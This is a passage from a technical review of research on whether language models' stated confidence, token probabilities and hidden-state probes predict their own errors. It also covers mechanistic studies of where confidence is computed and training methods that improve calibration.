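The study didn't test stated confidence, and in its main tests the models judged options they were given rather than their own answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction from the science questions to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Choosing perfectly among those answers would have given 46.7%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the difference in format between short options and full sentences. This null result is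 more relevant to predicting a model's own errors than the gain of 32 points.

### What hidden states add

A developer who can read a model's hidden states can also use its output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore measures how much hidden states improve a predictor that already uses information from the output. In one of the paper's two tasks, correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. The other was multiple choice.

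| Task | AUROC gain for Qwen | AUROC gain for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice was clearly larger than 0.02. Hidden states alone predicted errors better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but they added less there because the identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. A probe's high score is therefore weak evidence that it adds anything to signals that are easier to get.

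Kazei suggests that the gains can be small because a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as the answer. This would fit Kazei's finding that hidden states added little to text-based classifiers for a small Qwen model. By contrast, a model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model itself determines that.

Probes may miss some errors for this reason. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that one type of false answer has distinctive hidden states and is easy to detect, while another has hidden states that largely overlap with those of true answers. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. If so, a model that strongly associates Australia with Sydney could name Sydney as the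 capital with much the same hidden states as when it gives a right answer.

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden states at the exact tokens that contain the answer. It detected errors better than existing techniques did, but it generalized only to tasks that require similar skills, so this advantage also depends on having graded answers from such tasks.

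### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

None of the comparisons between stated confidence and internal signals meets all four conditions. Each tests both methods on the same model and questions, though Yang and colleagues gave stated confidence more computation. The table lists the other three conditions and the result.

| Comparison | Stated score recalibrated | New topics | Text-only baseline | Result |
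|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues, trained forecaster | No | Yes | No | Equal discrimination; probe better calibrated |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM models | No | No | No | Probe better calibrated; discrimination clearly better in one of two models |
| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Harder contests | No | Probe discriminates better; stated slightly better calibrated |
| Miao and Ungar | No | No | No | Probe-guided numbers much better calibrated |
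| Yang and colleagues, Olmo and Qwen | Yes | No | No | Probe moderately better |
| Yang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B | Yes | No | No | Stated better |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | No, but this hardly affects AUROC | No | First step only | Probe discriminates much better |
| Marashian and colleagues | Only the threshold for flagging errors | No training topic | No | Stated equal or better at finding errors; entropy better calibrated |

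Probes predict errors much better than stated confidence when a model gives nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-3B did. Their advantage is small when the stated confidence already ranks answers well but is too high or too low overall, as with the trained forecaster. Asking can beat the probe when the model reasons before rating and the probe sees only the question. This pattern suggests that probes help less with models that state their confidence well, but all the comparisons in the table use open models.

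The choice of method also depends on whether you have access to the model's internals, whether you have graded answers, and cost. The AUROCs below come from different models and questions, so they indicate what each method can achieve but not which is best.

| Method | Access | Labels needed | Extra cost per answer | AUROC in tests | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None | One short reply, or more with reasoning | Cacioli: 0.50 to 0.81 | Same high number for most answers |
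| Stated confidence, recalibrated | Text | Graded answers | The same | Almost unchanged | Correction may not fit new topics |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text | None | Several more answers | Farquhar and colleagues: 0.79; Yuan and colleagues: 0.82 | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, but examples help | One short query | Farquhar and colleagues: 0.70; Yuan and colleagues: 0.72 | Poor calibration without examples |
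| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | None | None | Yuan and colleagues: 0.68; Sarfati and colleagues: 0.75 to 0.87 | Depends on wording |
| Classifier on the question's text | Text | Thousands of graded answers | Almost none | Seo and colleagues: 0.67 to 0.83 | New topics; can't judge a particular attempt |
| Probe on the question | Hidden states | A few hundred graded answers | Almost none | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues: 0.50 to 0.88 | Mathematics; can't judge a particular attempt |
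| Probe on the answer | Hidden states | Dozens to thousands of graded answers | Almost none | Sarfati and colleagues: 0.76 to 0.93; Yuan and colleagues: 0.72 to 0.96 | New tasks and formats; false answers that resemble recalled facts |

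## What does a reported confidence track, before and after training?

A good test score is evidence that a model's stated confidence is useful, but it doesn't show how the model produces the number. The model might repeat a figure that is common in its training text, report the probability it assigns to its answer, or judge the answer separately from producing it. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the model's hidden states and checking whether its stated confidence changes too.

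### Computed on request or stored with the answer?

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when asked for it. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its hidden states, and retrieves it when asked.

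A model computes the hidden state at each position only from the text up to that position, so the order of the text makes it possible to test when the model computes its confidence. The prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model wrote its grade. At the line break, the model had read its answer but not the request for a rating. If the hidden state there already contained a confidence, the model must have computed it before the request.

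Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. It answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its grades had an AUROC of 0.71.

In the *steering* experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for 25 answers it had graded highest and for 25 it had graded lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction represents confidence rather than correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model writes its grade, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, so the information seems to reach the line break first. Steering had no effect at the position just after the line break or at the last position before the answer.

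*Patching* tests whether the line break holds enough information to set the rating. The researchers replaced the representation of the answer's words with an average over other questions, which hid the answer from the model, and its confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone, in a single layer, brought back part of the original confidence, while restoring it at the next position brought back none.

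The *swap* experiment tested whether the hidden state at the line break affects the confidence rating or only contains features of the answer that correlate with it. The researchers took this hidden state from a low-confidence answer and inserted it while the model was rating a high-confidence answer to another question. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had a smaller effect, so most of the change came from the difference in confidence rather than from the disturbance caused by swapping.

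The researchers used *attention blocking* to trace how the information moves between positions. They stopped one position from drawing on another and counted how often the rating changed. The table gives the results for a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Most affected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Line break can't draw on the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
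| Final colon can't draw on the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon can't draw on the question or answer | About 10% | No clear peak |
| Control: final colon can't draw on the position after the line break | About 10% | No clear peak |

The evidence favours cached retrieval, though probably not as the only mechanism. Blocking the route from the line break to the colon left about four fifths of the ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, the block had no more effect than the control, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels instead through the instructions, which contain more than a hundred tokens. But the model could also do some of its evaluation after the request, while reading those instructions, because the researchers stopped only the final colon from drawing on the question and answer. The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see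 an answer it had "previously provided", which may hint that an assessment is coming. The experiments are therefore evidence that a model evaluates an answer while reading it back, but only indirect evidence that it does so whenever it answers a question.

The line break played a similar role with numerical ratings, with mathematics and exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching and swapping also worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but erasing the information at the line break did not disrupt its ratings, possibly because the written reasoning contained other copies of that information.

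### More than token probabilities

Token probabilities explain little of Gemma's stated confidence in its answers. Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, which together explained only 10% of the variation in confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The model's ratings of the same answers under a different prompt explained about 40%, so even the part of its confidence that is stable across prompts isn't mainly a readout of token probabilities.

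Despite this result, stated confidence could still depend on output consistency, because the six summaries describe only the answer the model wrote, not how it spread the remaining probability over other answers. The extra information also may not be about correctness. The average token probability predicted which answers were right slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

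### Likely to be right, or ready to commit?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* examines what that extra information might be about. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to withdraw it and say "I don't know". When the model gave its rating, it didn't know that this choice was coming. The researcher could therefore compare how well the same rating predicted two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it:

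gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. The average gap for token probabilities was not distinguishable from zero.

If stated confidence has a higher AUROC for predicting which answers a model withdraws than for predicting which are correct, that gap alone doesn't prove that the confidence tracks something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 90% and another 100 a confidence of 60%, and both figures match its accuracy exactly. If it withdraws every answer below 70%, its confidence predicts withdrawal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.70, because 10 of the high-confidence answers are wrong and 60 of the low-confidence ones are right. The gap is 0.30, even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

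The study therefore removed from each signal the part predictable from the other and tested what remained. The table covers four non-reasoning models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on two multiple-choice tests, making eight combinations. The stated confidence was one of ten named grades. The last three columns give medians.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Remainder: AUROC for the decision | Remainder: AUROC for correctness |
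|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not predict still helped predict what the model would do, but not whether it was right. Pure noise should predict neither, so the study concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a separate readiness to commit.

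This conclusion goes further than the test allows. If a model withdraws an answer whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff, any noise in that confidence also affects the decision. The part of the confidence that doesn't predict correctness would then still predict the decision, even if the model were only making a poor estimate of whether it was right. For example, a model wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia would rate that answer highly and stand by it. The result is good evidence that part of the stated confidence doesn't predict correctness, and that part doesn't help a user find errors. But the result doesn't show whether that part is a separate readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right.

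The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, where it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But token probabilities were no longer the better predictor of correctness, since stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations where both were available. One likely reason is that a reasoning model resolves most of its uncertainty before it writes the final answer, so the probability of that answer is nearly always high.

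The study also trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, before the model had read about the choice to commit or withdraw. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Some gap between the two is expected, because the model itself makes the decision.

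The two probes found directions almost at right angles, so moving a hidden state along one hardly changes the other probe's prediction. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found a similar separation between the directions for calibration and stated confidence.

Steering provided some causal evidence that both stated confidence and token probability influence whether Gemma 4 withdraws an answer. The researcher took the direction separating high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability, and added or subtracted the rest just before the model made its choice. Lowering confidence made the model withdraw more answers. Raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% of its answers to begin with. Steering along the part specific to token probability also changed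 how often the model withdrew answers.

### Noticing errors and correcting them

Evaluating an answer after writing it might also help a model notice mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered and rated its confidence, then saw its answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It caught only about a third of its errors, but when it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong about five times in six. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence did (0.74). A probe of the hidden state at the line break predicted this better, with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.96 depending on the analysis. The hidden state therefore contained more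 information about the model's coming verdict than its stated confidence did. But predicting the verdict is different from detecting the error, because the model endorsed most of its wrong answers.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Stated confidence did not predict which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.52). The probe did slightly better, at 0.61, on the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.77. Hidden states may therefore contain some information about whether a model can fix its mistake, but the evidence from Gemma is weak.

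Patching again supported a causal role for the line break. Hiding the answer almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, reducing its d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break hidden state at one layer brought d′ back to 0.89. Erasing the information at the line break alone had no effect, but erasing it at the answer's last token impaired error detection, and erasing it at both impaired detection further in some layers. The model therefore seems to store the evaluation at the line break and in at least one other place.

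### Do the three findings fit together?

Stated confidence contains information that token probabilities lack, but this information does little to predict whether an answer is correct. These findings are compatible if a model forms a judgement of its answer soon after completing it, and uses this judgement when it states a confidence, checks the answer or decides whether to stand by it. Such a judgement can contain much more information than token probabilities without being more accurate.

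How well a model's stated confidence tracks correctness seems to depend on the task. In the error-correction study, Gemma 3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on open-ended trivia questions, almost as high as the 0.76 for token probabilities. In the commitment study, stated confidence was clearly worse than token probabilities on multiple-choice tests.

The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led all of them and the experiments on hidden states mostly used Google's Gemma models. None of the studies tested whether the stored judgement mainly measures how consistent the model's outputs are, which the training experiments below would suggest.

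### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy before answering. The multiple-choice questions came from a multi-subject exam (MMLU-Pro), medical exams and an arithmetic test. The multi-subject exam and the arithmetic test each had two versions, one with four options per question and one with ten. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

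The researchers tested the models on whole topics kept out of the training data. For example, they trained models on subjects such as biology, law and physics, and tested them on philosophy, history and computer science. Before training, they asked each model for its percentage chance of being right, and the replies had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the model's accuracy. They then added a linear probe and a small set of trainable weights to each model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. On the held-out topics, the average correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model on every test.

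The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 doesn't measure the effect of training alone, because the earlier figure comes from written percentages and the later one from a probe. Some of the information may have been in the hidden states before training. Training a probe on the unchanged model would have helped to separate the effect of training from the effect of switching measurements.

The researchers' method may also have lowered the first figure. They gave the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, read only the first five tokens of each reply, and discarded replies that didn't contain exactly one percentage. Still, poor stated confidence is common in models of this size. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage.

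Training also left the modified models unable to answer questions, so each is better described as a separate predictor built from the original model than as a chatbot that has learned to state its confidence.

### Why a reliable error escapes

Yax and colleagues compared the trained predictions with two properties of each answer, its accuracy and its output consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

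Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly across them. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers four cities, the model's accuracy is the probability it gives Canberra.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Consistency |
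|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the capital | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Believes it is Sydney | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Is torn between two cities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

When asked for Australia's capital, the model that usually answers Canberra and the one that usually answers Sydney are equally consistent, but their accuracies are 0.97 and 0.01. A predictor that relies only on consistency has to give them the same rating.

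A predictor that relies only on consistency can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model has a consistency of 0.88 on each of 100 questions. It answers 90 of them correctly 97% of the time and the other 10 correctly only 1% of the time. If the predictor gives all 100 the same confidence, squared error is lowest at their average accuracy, 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.87. This prediction is perfectly calibrated over the whole group. It is off by only 0.10 on the 90 questions the model reliably gets right, but by 0.86 on the 10 it reliably gets wrong, so it misses all 10 of those errors.

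The trained models behaved much like this on unfamiliar topics. When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on new medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high ratings to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

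Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The medical test covered separate subjects, such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. The arithmetic-trained models' predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy on medical and multi-subject questions. The farther a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency relative to accuracy (r = 0.49).

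The models' predictions also followed consistency early in training and matched accuracy closely only later. On the exam questions, they matched accuracy closely only for the questions used in training. Yax and colleagues compare a model learning its accuracy on familiar topics to an outside observer learning it from the model's record. By contrast, a model can estimate the consistency of its own answers for any question. That ability doesn't establish privileged access, because an outsider could measure consistency by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

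The probe read the model's last layer, where the probabilities of the options are nearly computed. To test whether the effect depended on this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the model. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the predictions still followed consistency, so the effect doesn't depend on reading the last layer. The closer match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

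Yax and colleagues suggest that some errors that a model makes consistently may be undetectable from inside the model, because its false beliefs may be as strong as its true ones. They tested small, compressed models that answered without reasoning, so their study can't show that this limit holds in general. A model that reasons through a question may generate a fact that contradicts its first answer.

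### Limited transfer between confidence tasks

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write better confidence ratings, so the ratings before and after training can be compared directly. The training questions came from a multi-subject exam, school mathematics and trivia. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering correctly.

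Training on ratings worked well for new questions from the same test sets. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06 after training on all three subjects. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from better answers. The next table gives the AUROC of its stated confidence on three kinds of question not in the training data.

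| Training | Common misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ratings only | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons only | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Training the model to rate answers also improved its ratings on new subjects, but training it to compare questions did not improve its ratings. Training on ratings did not generally improve its comparisons either; the only significant gain was on medical questions. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines, not a single sense of uncertainty that it could express in either form. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings and also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons, but not Llama's.

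The researchers set the training target for each question by measuring how often the model's sampled answers agreed, then using the measured accuracy of answers with similar agreement. If 90% of the answers with full agreement are right, an answer the model gives every time gets a target of about 0.90, whether it is right or wrong. Training on these targets therefore teaches the model to be confident in errors it makes consistently. Consistent with this, training on ratings raised the ECE on common misconceptions from 0.10 to 0.18, though the change was not statistically significant and the AUROC improved.

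Steyvers and colleagues also argue that the model's comparisons reflect its consistency more than its correctness. Their results support this on the multi-subject exam, where the trained model's choices had an AUROC of 0.72 for consistency and 0.64 for correctness. On trivia, the AUROC was 0.74 for consistency and 0.81 for correctness, so the pattern isn't general.

### Starting from a narrow range of ratings

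Another approach is to reward a model for accurate ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers with ratings, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. One common reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards honest confidence ratings.

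According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a practical obstacle to training is that the model can learn only from ratings it writes, and before training it writes few low ones. The paper calls the initial distribution of ratings the *confidence prior*. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of these initial ratings were below 0.5, and high ratings were common even for wrong answers.

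The mathematics shows why this slows learning. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes rating i, u_i the expected reward for that rating, and J the average expected reward over all ratings. The pressure to make rating i more likely is then

π_i × (u_i − J)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and rates its confidence as either 0.9 or 0.3. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for a rating of 0.9 and 0.21 for a rating of 0.3, so 0.3 is better. The training pressure towards 0.3 is the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by how far its penalty falls below the model's average penalty. If the model writes each rating half the time, the pressure is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it writes 0.3 only 2% of the time, the pressure is 0.02 × 0.35, or about 0.007. The better rating is reinforced about thirteen times more slowly at first because the model rarely writes it. This calculation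 leaves out how the training method rescales rewards, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wide range of ratings before reinforcement learning starts. For each question, they generate 50 responses and give each a target rating halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. They use equal numbers of examples for each target, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in right responses. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds.

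| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The combination was best on every measure, and CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods. But the narrow starting range was less of a barrier than the paper's argument suggests. The AUROC did not rise during reinforcement learning alone, yet the model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.82 on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

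CalibSFT's targets also differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues in how they treat reliable errors. CalibSFT uses graded answers, so a question the model always gets wrong has a target of 0, however consistent its answers are. This trains the model to lower its confidence in such errors. Yax and colleagues also trained their models on graded answers, but on distant topics the predictions still followed consistency. The CalibSFT tests did not score reliable errors separately, so it is unknown whether its lower ratings extend to reliable errors on new topics.
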